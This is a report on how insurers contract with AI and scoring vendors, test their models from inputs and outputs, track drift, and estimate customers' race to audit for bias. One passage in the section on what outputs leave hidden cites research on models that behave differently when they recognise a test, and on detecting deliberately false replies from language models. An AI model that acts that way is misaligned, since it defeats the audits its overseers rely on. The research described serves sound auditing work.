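Some changes begin with the vendor's suppliers. If the aerial survey company replaces its cameras, roof scores may shift even if the vendor's software stays the same. The vendor can warn the insurer only if the survey company has told the vendor, so the insurer wants the same duties in the vendor's contracts with its suppliers. A small vendor may not be able to get them, particularly from a developer of general-purpose models that sells on standard terms. The insurer usually cannot enforce those contracts itself. The most it can get may be a list of suppliers and a right to end its own contract with the vendor if an important one changes.

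### Warranties and indemnities

A warranty is a promise about a product that gives the buyer a legal claim if the promise is false. Business Law Today (2024) lists performance, accuracy and legal compliance among the things a vendor can warrant. A promise to comply with "applicable law" may give an insurer little protection. Rating laws apply to the insurer, so a vendor could keep that promise while selling a score that is illegal to use in pricing. A warranty about specific facts, such as which characteristics the model uses and which bias tests the vendor ran, is easier to enforce.

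Under an indemnity, the vendor agrees to cover some of the insurer's costs, such as the cost of a lawsuit. A clause that covers only patent or copyright infringement claims does not cover a homeowner's claim of being overcharged. A clause limited to "third-party claims" may leave out refunds that a regulator orders. The vendor may also argue that the insurer's renewal rule caused the loss, rather than the score. To answer that, the insurer needs a record of the score, the model version and the rule behind each decision.

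### How much a liability cap leaves uncovered

Suppose the roof score wrongly raises premiums for 40,000 of the insurer's 200,000 policyholders, and a regulator orders the insurer to refund each of them $150, or $6 million in total. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the insurer can recover at most $300,000, or 5% of the refunds. It pays the other $5.7 million itself, even if the vendor admits that its score caused the overcharges.

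A cap at this level is common. Most contracts for software rented over the internet (software as a service, or SaaS) limit liability to 12 months of fees, according to *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet). Here's Why*, a post by TermScout, which rates and certifies technology contracts.

The insurer might not recover even the $300,000. Many AI vendors also exclude indirect and consequential losses, according to Mondaq's *10 critical clauses for ai vendor contracts*. The vendor could argue that the refunds fall under that exclusion. It could also argue that the refunds are not a loss, because the insurer is only returning money it should never have collected.

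A higher cap would help only up to a point. A cap of five years' fees would cover a quarter of the refunds, and full cover would require a cap of 20 times the annual fee. The vendor has good reason to refuse a cap that high, since one flaw can affect all its customers at once. If 50 customers were in the same position, it would owe $300 million for refunds while collecting $15 million a year in fees. If the vendor went bankrupt, the insurer would recover only part of what it was owed, even with an uncapped promise, so it should ask what insurance the vendor carries.

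### Suspension and exit

The hypothetical insurer could save more by dropping the score early than by making a capped claim against the vendor. If the affected policies renew evenly through the year and the insurer drops the score after three months, 10,000 policyholders will have paid the wrong premium and refunds will fall to $1.5 million. That saves $4.5 million, 15 times the most it could recover from the vendor.

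A right to terminate for breach may be too slow. If the vendor has 30 days to fix the problem and the insurer must keep using the score meanwhile, about 3,300 more affected policies will renew. A wrong score may not even be a breach if the vendor never warranted accuracy. The insurer therefore needs a separate right to suspend use of the score when it is faulty, regardless of who caused the fault.

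The insurer also needs a replacement for the vendor's score. It could send inspectors for a while or fall back on the age of the roof, but if the score is part of its filed prices, it may have to file new ones. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association warned in its 2026 letter on vendor registration that if data suppliers declined to register, insurers would have to abandon long-standing models or pay to redevelop and retrain them. An insurer that leaves a vendor should at least keep its past scores, because it needs them to work out who is owed a refund.

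### Who can get these terms

Small insurers objected to the contract provisions as soon as the NAIC published its first draft. According to the minutes of the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2023), Jim Hodges of the National Alliance of Life Companies, a group of small and mid-sized insurers, said at an August 2023 meeting that smaller companies may not get the same cooperation from vendors as large ones. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association thought larger insurers might have the same difficulty.

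Some companies had told Humphreys, Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, that they could require vendors to cooperate with insurance departments, while smaller ones felt they had "little to no power" to negotiate such terms. He asked whether states might license vendors instead, much as they license the rating organisations that help insurers set prices.

The NAIC first responded by softening the text, adding the condition "where appropriate and available" in its second draft. The National Alliance of Life Companies and the American InsurTech Council both welcomed the condition in their letters to the NAIC, and both repeated that smaller companies are less able to negotiate. The condition does not help a small insurer obtain audit rights. The NAIC later set up its task force on third-party data and models.

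The objections came from trade groups that wanted lighter duties, and they don't show how often vendors refused requests. Some insurers have had more bargaining power than their vendors. In February 2026, Erica Everson of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute told the NAIC working group about a federal merger investigation of claims-software vendors, dating back to 2003. One of the companies had said that insurers held so much economic power over it that it could not act anticompetitively. Everson said insurers had also required vendors to build custom software for them and had provided $500,000 to $600,000 to fund it.

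TermScout's contract data provide broader evidence. The table combines figures Mack reports in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* with the SaaS figure for intellectual-property claims from Law Journal Newsletters (2025).

| Contract term | AI vendors | SaaS or wider market |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
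| Commits the vendor to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Indemnifies the customer against intellectual-property claims | 33% | 58% |
| Lets the vendor use data beyond what the service requires | 92% | 63% |

AI vendors cap their liability only slightly more often than other software companies, but they make far fewer promises about the product. A vendor with the rights in the last row might use one insurer's claims records to improve a score that it sells to that insurer's competitors.

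The figures are only a rough guide to insurance. Mack describes the AI contracts as a "sampling" without saying how many there were, and they come from various AI vendors, not just those that sell to insurers. The published percentages do not cover audit rights or change notices. TermScout does not yet score clauses specific to AI, because there is no settled market practice to compare them with. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a contract-software company, lists AI audit rights among the clauses "becoming standard" and accuracy warranties among those still in dispute. If that is right, insurers may find it easier to negotiate access than compensation.

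An insurer that can win only a few terms would probably do best to ask for notice of changes, permission to test the model and show regulators the results, and a right to suspend its use. These terms cost the vendor much less than a high liability cap, and in the refund example, stopping early was worth far more than the claim.

### Model clauses and shared audits

Published model clauses can save a small insurer much of the cost of drafting. The European Union's model clauses for public bodies that buy AI, revised in March 2025, come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They go well beyond the two terms the Model Bulletin recommends, with duties on data, technical documentation and human oversight. But they leave liability to the rest of the contract, so they would not raise the 5% in the refund example. A public body can make the clauses a condition of bidding,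 whereas a small insurer choosing between two roof scores may have to accept the vendor's terms.

Several customers could also split the cost of one audit. If an independent audit of the roof score cost $150,000, half the annual fee, the hypothetical insurer would probably not commission it alone. Fifteen customers could do it for $10,000 each, and the vendor would have to open its systems only once. The Insured Retirement Institute made a similar proposal, that vendors could certify to an industry standard, but the vendor might then choose and pay the certifier, whereas the customers could do so in a pooled audit.

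For a pooled audit to work, each customer's contract has to let the auditor report to the whole group and let the customers discuss the findings. The report should give error rates by region, roof type and tree cover, so each insurer can work out the average error rate for its own houses. Each insurer would still have to check its own renewal rule. The customers should also agree at the start who will pay for a new audit when the vendor retrains the model.

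## Testing a vendor's model from its inputs and outputs

An insurer with black-box access to a vendor's model can learn a lot without seeing the code. Banks buy models on similar terms. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They acknowledge that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but still consider validating vendor products an important part of managing model risk. They describe it as sound practice to compare a vendor model's outputs with real outcomes and to monitor the model in use. The guidance is not binding and does not cover generative AI, but its approach suits an insurer testing a roof score.

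Suppose the hypothetical home insurer has won the right to submit photographs of its choice to the version of the roof software it uses. It also has years of claims records, and its cheapest test uses them.

### Scoring past policies

In a backtest, the insurer scores policies from a past year and compares the scores with the claims that followed:

1. Choose a year that began after the vendor's training data ended, so the model cannot have learned from that year's claims. The International Actuarial Association's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence Models or Systems* (2025) calls this an "out-of-time" sample.
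2. Submit photographs taken before each policy year began. A later one may show damage or repairs from the very claim the score should predict.
3. Record the scores before anyone looks up the claims.
4. Sort the policies into bands by score and count the claims in each band.
5. Compare each count with the number the insurer's prices assume for that band.

Some of the difference between expected and actual claims will be luck. If the insurer expects a share p = 5% of the n = 2,000 policies in a band to have a claim, the expected count is np = 100. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)) = √95, or about 9.7. The count will fall within 1.96 standard deviations of 100 about 95% of the time, so anything from roughly 81 to 119 is unsurprising. A count of 130 would be about three standard deviations above the expected count, and the insurer should look for a reason.

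The table gives invented results for five bands of 2,000 policies each.

| Roof condition according to the score | Expected claim frequency | Expected claims | Unsurprising range | Actual claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2% | 40 | 28–52 | 44 |
| Good | 3% | 60 | 45–75 | 71 |
| Fair | 5% | 100 | 81–119 | 108 |
| Poor | 7% | 140 | 118–162 | 133 |
| Worst | 10% | 200 | 174–226 | 168 |

Only the worst band falls outside its range. With five bands, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will fall outside by luck, so this alone is weak evidence of a fault. But suppose the insurer splits the band using a map of tree cover. The 800 houses in the open had 81 claims, close to the expected 80, while the 1,200 under trees had 87 instead of 120, a shortfall of more than three standard deviations. The software has probably put sound but shaded roofs in the worst band. Because the insurer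 chose this split after seeing the results, it should test the pattern on another year's policies.

A backtest of this size misses moderate errors. If the true claim frequency in the middle band were 6% instead of 5%, the count would still land between 81 and 119 about half the time. With 20,000 policies, the insurer would expect 1,000 claims, give or take 60, and a true rate of 6% would produce about 1,200, well outside that range. Storms make the test less precise, because one hailstorm can damage hundreds of roofs at once. If storms doubled the variance, the middle band's original range of 81–119 would widen to 73–127. The insurer also has no claims data on houses it turned away, so it cannot backtest the score on them.

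Hospitals have published better evidence than insurers on how a vendor's model performs for different buyers. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested Epic Systems' model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Their main measure was the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests at three sites.

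Epic's figures were therefore fair as an average, but a hospital could not have used them to set its alert threshold. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 points out of 100 and another needed 37. An insurer that copied a renewal threshold from the vendor's other customers could likewise end up with one that was too high or too low.

The results also depended on what the researchers counted. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours, instead of judging each visit as a whole, the AUROC fell to between 0.75 and 0.86. An insurer will get different results if it counts all claims, only roof claims or only roof claims above a certain size, so it should decide which claims to count before it sees any scores.

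The first version of Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals had adopted, had done much worse in older tests by outsiders. Its AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, from 2024, cites research in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct.

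### Running the model silently

In a silent parallel run, the vendor's model scores incoming renewals, but the insurer still decides them through its existing process and no underwriter sees the scores. Medical researchers call this silent evaluation, which *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines as testing a model in its intended setting without affecting patient care.

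The hypothetical insurer renews about 50,000 policies in three months. Suppose its existing rules flag 2,000 houses for non-renewal and the score flags 3,000, with 1,200 in common. The two methods then give different results for 2,600 houses, 800 flagged only by the rules and 1,800 only by the score. The insurer could send inspectors to a random 200 from each group. If 150 of the 200 flagged only by the score have sound roofs, using the score would have wrongly denied renewal to about 1,350 owners in one quarter. The insurer should also inspect some houses for which the two methods give the same result, since both may be wrong.

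A silent run can also reveal practical problems that don't show up in a tidy set of old records. Epic's developers advise against relying on scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues followed this advice, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases from the test, depending on the health system. Similarly, a home insurer might find that the vendor has no recent photograph for a tenth of the houses it insures.

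In a silent run, nobody acts on the scores, so the scores cannot change the outcome. Once a roof score is in use, a warning letter may lead an owner to replace the roof. The insurer then sees no claim and may count a correct warning as a false alarm. In the hospital study, a false alarm could have been counted as correct, because an alert might prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

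Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the model silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently, achieving an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. An insurer can make the same comparison after an update if the vendor keeps the old version available.

The main drawback is the wait, because a year's claims take at least a year to arrive. Inspections give results sooner. *The silent trial*, a 2022 paper on a kidney model, adds that the organisation needs enough cases, staff with AI expertise and somewhere to store the data. There is little guidance on how long to run the test or what result to accept. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by its researchers found huge variation in how hospitals conduct silent trials,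 and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* describes the practice as not yet standardised. An insurer would do well to write down its own pass mark before the test begins, when it has no result to defend.

### Changing one input at a time

If scores are worse for houses under trees, the cause may be the shade or something else about those houses, such as moss. The insurer can test this by changing the shade and keeping the roof the same. It should first submit the same photographs twice, because some AI systems give different outputs for the same input, and it needs to know how much of any difference is noise.

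Suppose the insurer then takes photographs of 400 roofs in full sun, adds a tree's shadow to a copy of each, and submits both versions to the model. The average score might fall by only 3 points out of 100 while 40 roofs drop below the renewal threshold. In that case, a shadow alone would change the decision for about 10% of such houses (between 7% and 13%, allowing for chance). The insurer should therefore check how many decisions change as well as how much the average score changes.

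When an input is a number, the insurer can vary it in small steps. For a telematics model, it could move the same trip from noon to midnight one hour at a time and plot the driving score. The International Actuarial Association lists two such plots as tools. An individual conditional expectation plot has one line for each driver or house, and a partial dependence plot shows the average of those lines. The average can hide a fault. If a shadow lowers the scores of slate roofs by 10 points and raises the scores of metal roofs by 10, the average line for equal numbers of each is flat.

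Tests with edited photographs can give misleading results because the software may react to traces of the editing. Two real photographs of the same roof, one taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day, make a fairer test. An insurer that can submit only addresses cannot run this test unless the vendor lets it choose between photographs of the same roof.

Tests can also miss faults that appear only when two or three conditions occur together. Testing every combination is rarely practical. Ten inputs with five settings each have nearly ten million combinations, which would cost almost $98,000 to test at one cent a score. The insurer has to choose combinations it has reason to suspect, such as slate roofs in shade.

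### Comparing with a simple transparent model

An insurer can build a simple model and check whether the purchased one does better. In the backtest above, the worst-scoring fifth of houses produced 168 of the 524 claims. If a regression on roof age, material and tree cover picked out a fifth that produced 175, the insurer could identify risky houses at least as well with a model it understands. For a fair comparison, it should build the regression on data from earlier years and test it on the same policies as the vendor's score.

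The insurer can also train a simple model to predict the vendor's scores instead of claims. Statisticians call this a surrogate. If the surrogate matches the scores closely, its terms approximately describe how the vendor's model behaves. The houses on which the two models disagree most are good candidates for inspection.

AI has made this kind of search much cheaper. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, built 32 models that predict stroke outcomes and planted one flaw in each of 24 of them. They then had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit each model three times using only its inputs and outputs. Astra's surrogates explained an average of 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, compared with 95.9% for surrogates fitted by a standard statistical method. Astra's surrogates were much longer, though, with a median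 of 128 terms against 42. Giving Astra the internal parameters of two neural networks raised the variation its surrogates explained only slightly, from 94.7% to 95.1%.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the same model, in which the researchers had reversed the effect of a fairly weak risk factor. A script they wrote to look for the three kinds of flaw found all 24.

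Most of the other faults that GPT-6 Astra reported were of little use. Of the 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Many of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, while 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra also reported problems in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw.

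A typical run took 16 minutes, so even a small insurer could do the search and would spend most of its effort checking the results. But the planted flaws were large and the prompt named all three kinds, so the experiment is weaker evidence that the search would find faults nobody thought to look for.

### Checking a random sample

People can check the model's outputs directly. To test the roof score, the insurer sends inspectors who have not seen the scores to randomly chosen houses. Two inspectors should visit some of the houses independently, a check the International Actuarial Association recommends for people who label test data. If the two disagree about 8% of roofs, an apparent error rate of 8% may come from the inspectors' mistakes as much as the software's.

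Software that makes no errors on a sample of houses may still make errors on others. If the software fails on a share p of all houses, the chance that n random houses all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 inspections without a failure, the insurer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

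One percent of 200,000 policies is still 2,000 houses. The insurer would need 3,000 inspections without a failure to lower the limit to 200 houses. A single failure in 300 inspections would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The formula holds only for the population sampled. If 1% of the insurer's houses have slate roofs, a random sample of 300 houses will include about three of them. Even if the model makes no errors on those three, the result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 63% on slate roofs, so the insurer needs a separate random sample of houses with slate roofs.

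Generative tools are harder to check, because two summaries of the same medical file can use different words and both be right. *Reimagining Model Validation* (Chan, Wu and Seabaugh, 2026) describes how the reinsurer RGA tested a tool from the vendor DigitalOwl that summarises medical records for underwriters. A second language model compared each complete summary with verified reference data. Another program compared the texts section by section, turning them into lists of numbers and measuring how similar the lists were.

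The second model mostly gave the complete summaries high marks. The section scores were lower and more varied, but where they were good, the complete summary nearly always got a good mark too. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because the article gives neither an error rate nor the number of cases, and RGA promotes the tool to other insurers. Agreement between the methods also proves little if both miss the same errors, and both would miss a diagnosis absent from the reference data. Chan and colleagues call expert review the benchmark for accuracy but cite its cost. An insurer could limit that cost by having underwriters read a random sample of the files and using the automated scores for the rest.

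### Retesting after updates

These results apply only to one version of the model. To check later versions, the insurer needs a frozen test set, which is a fixed collection of photographs stored with the inspectors' findings and the model's current scores. It submits the same photographs after every release. It has to store photographs rather than addresses, because the vendor may attach a newer picture to the same address.

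Suppose the set has 5,000 photographs, 3,000 of them of roofs under trees, and an update cuts accuracy on those shaded roofs from 80% to 75%. Correct scores for them fall from 2,400 to 2,250. Because both versions score the same photographs, the insurer can see which scores changed. If 300 went from right to wrong and 150 from wrong to right, luck is a very unlikely explanation for the drop, because an update that made the software neither better nor worse would split the 450 changes roughly evenly, with a standard deviation of about 11 around 225.

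Running the set every month can reveal changes that the vendor did not announce under the notice clause. But a vendor that keeps the photographs might train on them, and the software would then improve on the test set but not elsewhere. The insurer can guard against this by holding back a second set that it submits only occasionally. It should also add new cases over time, because an old set will lack the latest roof materials.

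The insurer can also track the distribution of scores across all its policies. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI), the sum of (a − e) ln(a/e) over the score bands, where e is a band's share of policies in a baseline period and a is its share now. In this example, five bands that started with equal shares now have unequal ones.

| Band | Baseline share (e) | Current share (a) | (a − e) ln(a/e) |
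|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 15% | 0.014 |
| 5 | 20% | 10% | 0.069 |
| Total | | | 0.135 |

Under a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means the scores are stable, 0.10 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and 0.25 or more is a substantial change. These cut-offs are conventions. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) cites research showing that the PSI expected from chance alone depends on the number of policies and bands. With five bands and 100 policies in each period, chance alone will push the PSI above about 0.19 one time in 20. With 200,000 policies in each period, that figure is about 0.0001. A PSI of 0.135 could therefore be due to chance in a small sample, but for the hypothetical insurer it is certainly a real change.

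*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes turning the index into a statistical test with known rates of false alarms and missed changes. The test would account for sample size, but a large insurer would find nearly every change statistically significant and would still have to decide which ones matter. The paper also warns that one small band can dominate the index. A band that grows from 0.5% to 5% of policies adds 0.10 to the index by itself.

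The PSI also ignores direction. It is 0.135 whether the band with the worst roofs has gained 20,000 houses (if that is band 1) or lost them (if band 1 holds the best roofs). A gain could lead to thousands of non-renewals, so the insurer should also count the houses that cross its renewal threshold.

Used together, the frozen set, the PSI and the claims can help explain a change.

| Scores on the frozen set | Scores on current policies | Claims in each band | Likely explanation |
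|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Shifted | May differ from expected | The vendor changed the model |
| Unchanged | Shifted | As expected | The insurer covers different houses, or their roofs have aged |
| Unchanged | Shifted | Differ from expected | New cameras or poorer photographs have distorted the scores |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Differ from expected | The link between roof condition and claims has changed, for example because hail has become more frequent |

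The International Actuarial Association calls a change in a model's inputs "data drift" and a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes "concept drift". The population stability index (PSI) cannot detect concept drift because it doesn't use claims data.

### What outputs leave hidden

An auditor can answer some questions about a model from its outputs alone. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used 1,650 small models to test how well simulated auditors could estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions. Access to a model's inner layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor had enough computing capacity to use them. The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the estimate's accuracy depends mainly on how many outputs the auditor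 collects.

For other questions, auditors needed access to the model's internals. A supplier may behave differently when it recognises a test, and auditors who saw only final predictions did no better than chance at spotting answers the researchers had altered. When auditors looked for deliberately false replies from language models, they did slightly better with 100 examples and one inner layer (an AUROC of 0.92) than with 3,000 examples and no inner layers (0.90). But opening up a model would not guarantee a reliable audit. Even with full access and the most data, the AUROC fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.67 on kinds of false reply the auditors had not trained on.

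A model may fail badly on a type of roof that the insurer has rarely covered, and a random sample will miss the failure. The insurer can deliberately test unusual roofs, but only the types it thinks of.

A vendor might use forbidden data that the insurer never supplies, such as by looking up the racial make-up of the neighbourhood around each address and feeding it into the score. The insurer cannot vary this information directly, but it could submit the same photograph under two addresses. A different score would prove that location matters, but the cause might be the local hail record, which is a legitimate input. To find out whether the model uses racial data, the insurer would need the vendor's list of inputs or someone with access to the model.

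**Leakage** occurs when training data contain traces of the outcome a model is meant to predict. A roof model trained on photographs taken after storms might learn that a blue tarpaulin predicts a claim. It would do very well in a backtest on similar photographs but much worse on renewals, because few owners put up a tarpaulin before the damage occurs. Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor, although doctors often order them because they already suspect an infection. Wong and colleagues list this among the possible reasons for the model's poor results. A silent run can show that performance has dropped, but not that leakage was the cause.

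*Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which proposes a way to audit language models with fewer queries, says its results can certify a model only on the measure and data the auditor used, and only at the time of the audit. An insurer that tests a model for errors on shaded roofs in March cannot cite the result as evidence about slate roofs, or about the model's errors in October.

### Explanation tools

When a test finds an error, the insurer will want to know why. Many vendors and auditors use SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs. Suppose the average roof scores 70 and one roof scores 50. Knowing only the roof's age would move the estimate from 70 to 60, knowing only the shade would move it to 64, and knowing both gives 50. Age therefore accounts for a drop of 10 points if SHAP adds it first and 14 if it adds it second, which SHAP averages to 12. Shade accounts for 6 or 10,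 an average of 8. The two averages add up to the 20-point difference between this roof and the average one.

The arithmetic is exact here, but with many inputs the software has to estimate the result. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026), a study of fraud detection, cites three risks of using SHAP for compliance. The estimate may not match what the model computes, it can change from one run to the next, and it does not establish that an input caused the prediction.

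*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that the explanation also depends on how the inputs are encoded. For instance, a vendor could record a roof's age in years or as one of five bands, and SHAP might give age a different weight in each case. An insurer comparing two vendors' explanations should first check that both encode their inputs the same way.

Correlated inputs cause a further problem. If neighbourhood and race are closely linked, SHAP may attribute a low score to neighbourhood even though it is a proxy for race. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that no after-the-fact method can fix this, and that a system can pass every such audit and "still be profoundly unfair". It says that inspecting the model's parameters and training data gives stronger assurance, but that the auditor still has to make assumptions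 about what causes what.

The International Actuarial Association concludes that some models may be unsuitable for actuarial work if nobody can meaningfully understand or validate the reasons for their outputs. An insurer could still use such a model for a limited purpose. Until the vendor can explain the errors on shaded roofs, the hypothetical insurer could use the score only to choose which houses to inspect, where a mistake would mean one wasted visit.

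## Bias evidence when the insurer does not record race

An insurer can test how a roof score treats shaded houses because it can see which houses are in shade. Most insurers do not record customers' race, so they usually cannot run the same test for racial groups. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, attribute the missing data to legal limits on collecting it, customers' reluctance to provide it and concern about how companies would use it. They point out that rules against discrimination often restrict the data needed to detect it.

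The vendor has scores for houses from many insurers but does not see whom each insurer accepted or what it charged. The insurer has those decisions, but only for its own customers, and it may not know what went into the score. Each has only part of the data needed to test for bias, and someone would still have to add data on race.

### The adverse impact ratio

The adverse impact ratio, a common measure of bias, is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the comparison group's. If an insurer approves 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, the ratio is 0.75. Under the four-fifths test, a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

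The same roof score can fail the test at one insurer and pass at another, because the ratio depends on the cutoff each insurer chooses. Suppose 20% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants score below 60, while 5% and 10% score below 40. An insurer that rejects scores below 60 has the ratio of 0.75 above, which fails. An insurer that rejects only scores below 40 approves 95% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.95, which passes.

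The second insurer still rejects Black applicants twice as often as white applicants. It passes easily because it rejects few people of either race, so an insurer should compare rejection rates as well as approval rates.

### Who can run the test

A vendor can pool data from all its customers, which helps when each insurer has few applicants from one group. If the hypothetical home insurer approves 60 of its 100 Black applicants, the true approval rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70% because of chance variation in such a small sample. Even if the white approval rate is exactly 80%, the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. With 5,000 Black applicants from 50 such insurers, that range would shrink to between 0.73 and 0.77.

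The vendor would need its customers' decisions to calculate that ratio. With scores alone, it can still report the share of each group below every possible threshold, and each insurer can look up the figures for the threshold it uses. The roof vendor receives addresses without names, so it could estimate race only from the neighbourhood unless its customers also sent names.

An insurer has its own decisions, and names and addresses from which to estimate race, but perhaps too few customers for a firm result.

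The third option is an intermediary that both sides trust. The insurer sends its decisions to the intermediary, the vendor sends its scores, and the intermediary links both to race data from another source. It returns only totals for each group, so the insurer never learns an individual customer's race. Xin and colleagues say this approach is often more transparent and statistically reliable than estimating race without safeguards.

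### How the FTC linked scores to race

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, used intermediaries in a study that Congress ordered in 2003. The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) covers 1.4 million car insurance policies from five companies, which together had 27% of the market. The agency obtained race data for part of this sample in several steps:

1. The insurers sent their policy records to EPIC, a firm of consulting actuaries, which forwarded them to the data company ChoicePoint.
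2. ChoicePoint added its own credit-based insurance score to each policy and replaced names and addresses with an anonymous identifier. The FTC received this file through EPIC.
3. For a sample of 400,000 policies, the credit bureau Experian looked for the customer's Social Security number or date of birth. It found one for 324,563 people and sent their details to the Social Security Administration.
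4. The Social Security Administration found records for 308,746 of them. It deleted the names, numbers and birth dates, then sent the FTC each person's race and identifier.

The FTC joined the files by identifier without holding any customer's name. But the official race records were incomplete, because before 1981 people applying for a Social Security card could describe themselves only as white, Black or other. More than half of the people with usable race data had given only this older answer. The FTC used their surname, birthplace, sex and neighbourhood to estimate which of them were Hispanic or Asian, basing the estimates on 91,519 people who had answered both versions of the question.

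The study found large differences in scores, where a low score means a higher predicted risk.

| Group | Where the group's median score fell among all scores | Change in average predicted claims cost from using scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white | 54th percentile | −1.6% |
| Asian | 52nd percentile | −4.9% |
| Hispanic | 32nd percentile | +4.2% |
| African American | 23rd percentile | +10% |

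The FTC then tested how far the scores acted as a proxy for race. When it added race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income to its model of claims, using scores raised predicted costs by 8.9% for African Americans and 3.5% for Hispanics, compared with 10.0% and 4.2% without those variables. The agency attributed the differences of 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points to the proxy effect. They make up about a ninth of the original increase for African Americans and a sixth of the increase for Hispanics.

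The study's data came from companies with an interest in the result. Some insurers that had contributed to an earlier industry study declined to share their records with the FTC, and ChoicePoint prepared the file used to judge its own score. Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour dissented from the report because she distrusted "the integrity of the underlying data set", according to insideARM. However, the FTC repeated the analysis with a score from Fair Isaac, a competitor of ChoicePoint, and got similar results. It also checked the insurers' claims figures against a separate industry database.

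The method would be hard for a single insurer to copy, because the FTC had a mandate from Congress and help from the agency that held the race records. A private intermediary would need another source, such as voter files from states that record race, but those files omit people who are not registered.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

Without such records, an insurer can estimate race with Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). This method starts with the racial make-up of people who share the customer's surname, then adjusts it for the first name and place of residence:

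P(race | surname, first name, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(place | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The insurer calculates the product for every racial group and divides each product by the sum of them all, so the probabilities add up to 100%. The last term is the share of a racial group's members who live in that place, not the share of the place's residents who belong to the group.

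For example, a customer might have a surname whose holders are 40% Black and 60% white. Her first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in her area. Multiplying these figures gives relative weights of 0.4 × 2 × 3 = 2.4 for Black and 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.6 for white. The probability that she is Black is therefore 2.4 / (2.4 + 0.6), or 80%.

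An older version of the method, BISG, leaves out first names. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (2024) gives the example of a person with the surname Diaz in ZIP code 90403. BISG estimates an 81% probability that this person is Hispanic and a 13% probability that they are white.

Multiplying the terms is valid only if surname, first name and place are independent among people of the same race. They often are not, for instance because relatives with the same surname live near each other. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) found that this dependence makes BISG less accurate for small minority groups.

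The census surname list also omits names that occur fewer than 100 times, which leaves out many minority surnames, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). Adding first names can reduce coverage further. In *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (2023), BIFSG's coverage of Black people was 43% worse than BISG's, mainly because the list of first names is limited.

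Xin and colleagues compared BIFSG's predictions with the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. They gave each voter the label with the highest probability. The table shows two kinds of accuracy calculated from their counts.

| Group | Share of the group that BIFSG labelled correctly | Share of people with this label who belonged to the group |
|---|---|---|
| White | 91% | 86% |
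| Black | 65% | 74% |
| Hispanic | 79% | 74% |
| Asian | 57% | 67% |
| Other | 13% | 20% |

Overall, 81% of BIFSG's labels were right, but it labelled nearly a third of Black voters as white. An insurer that compares approval rates by label needs the last column, because it shows how racially mixed each labelled group is.

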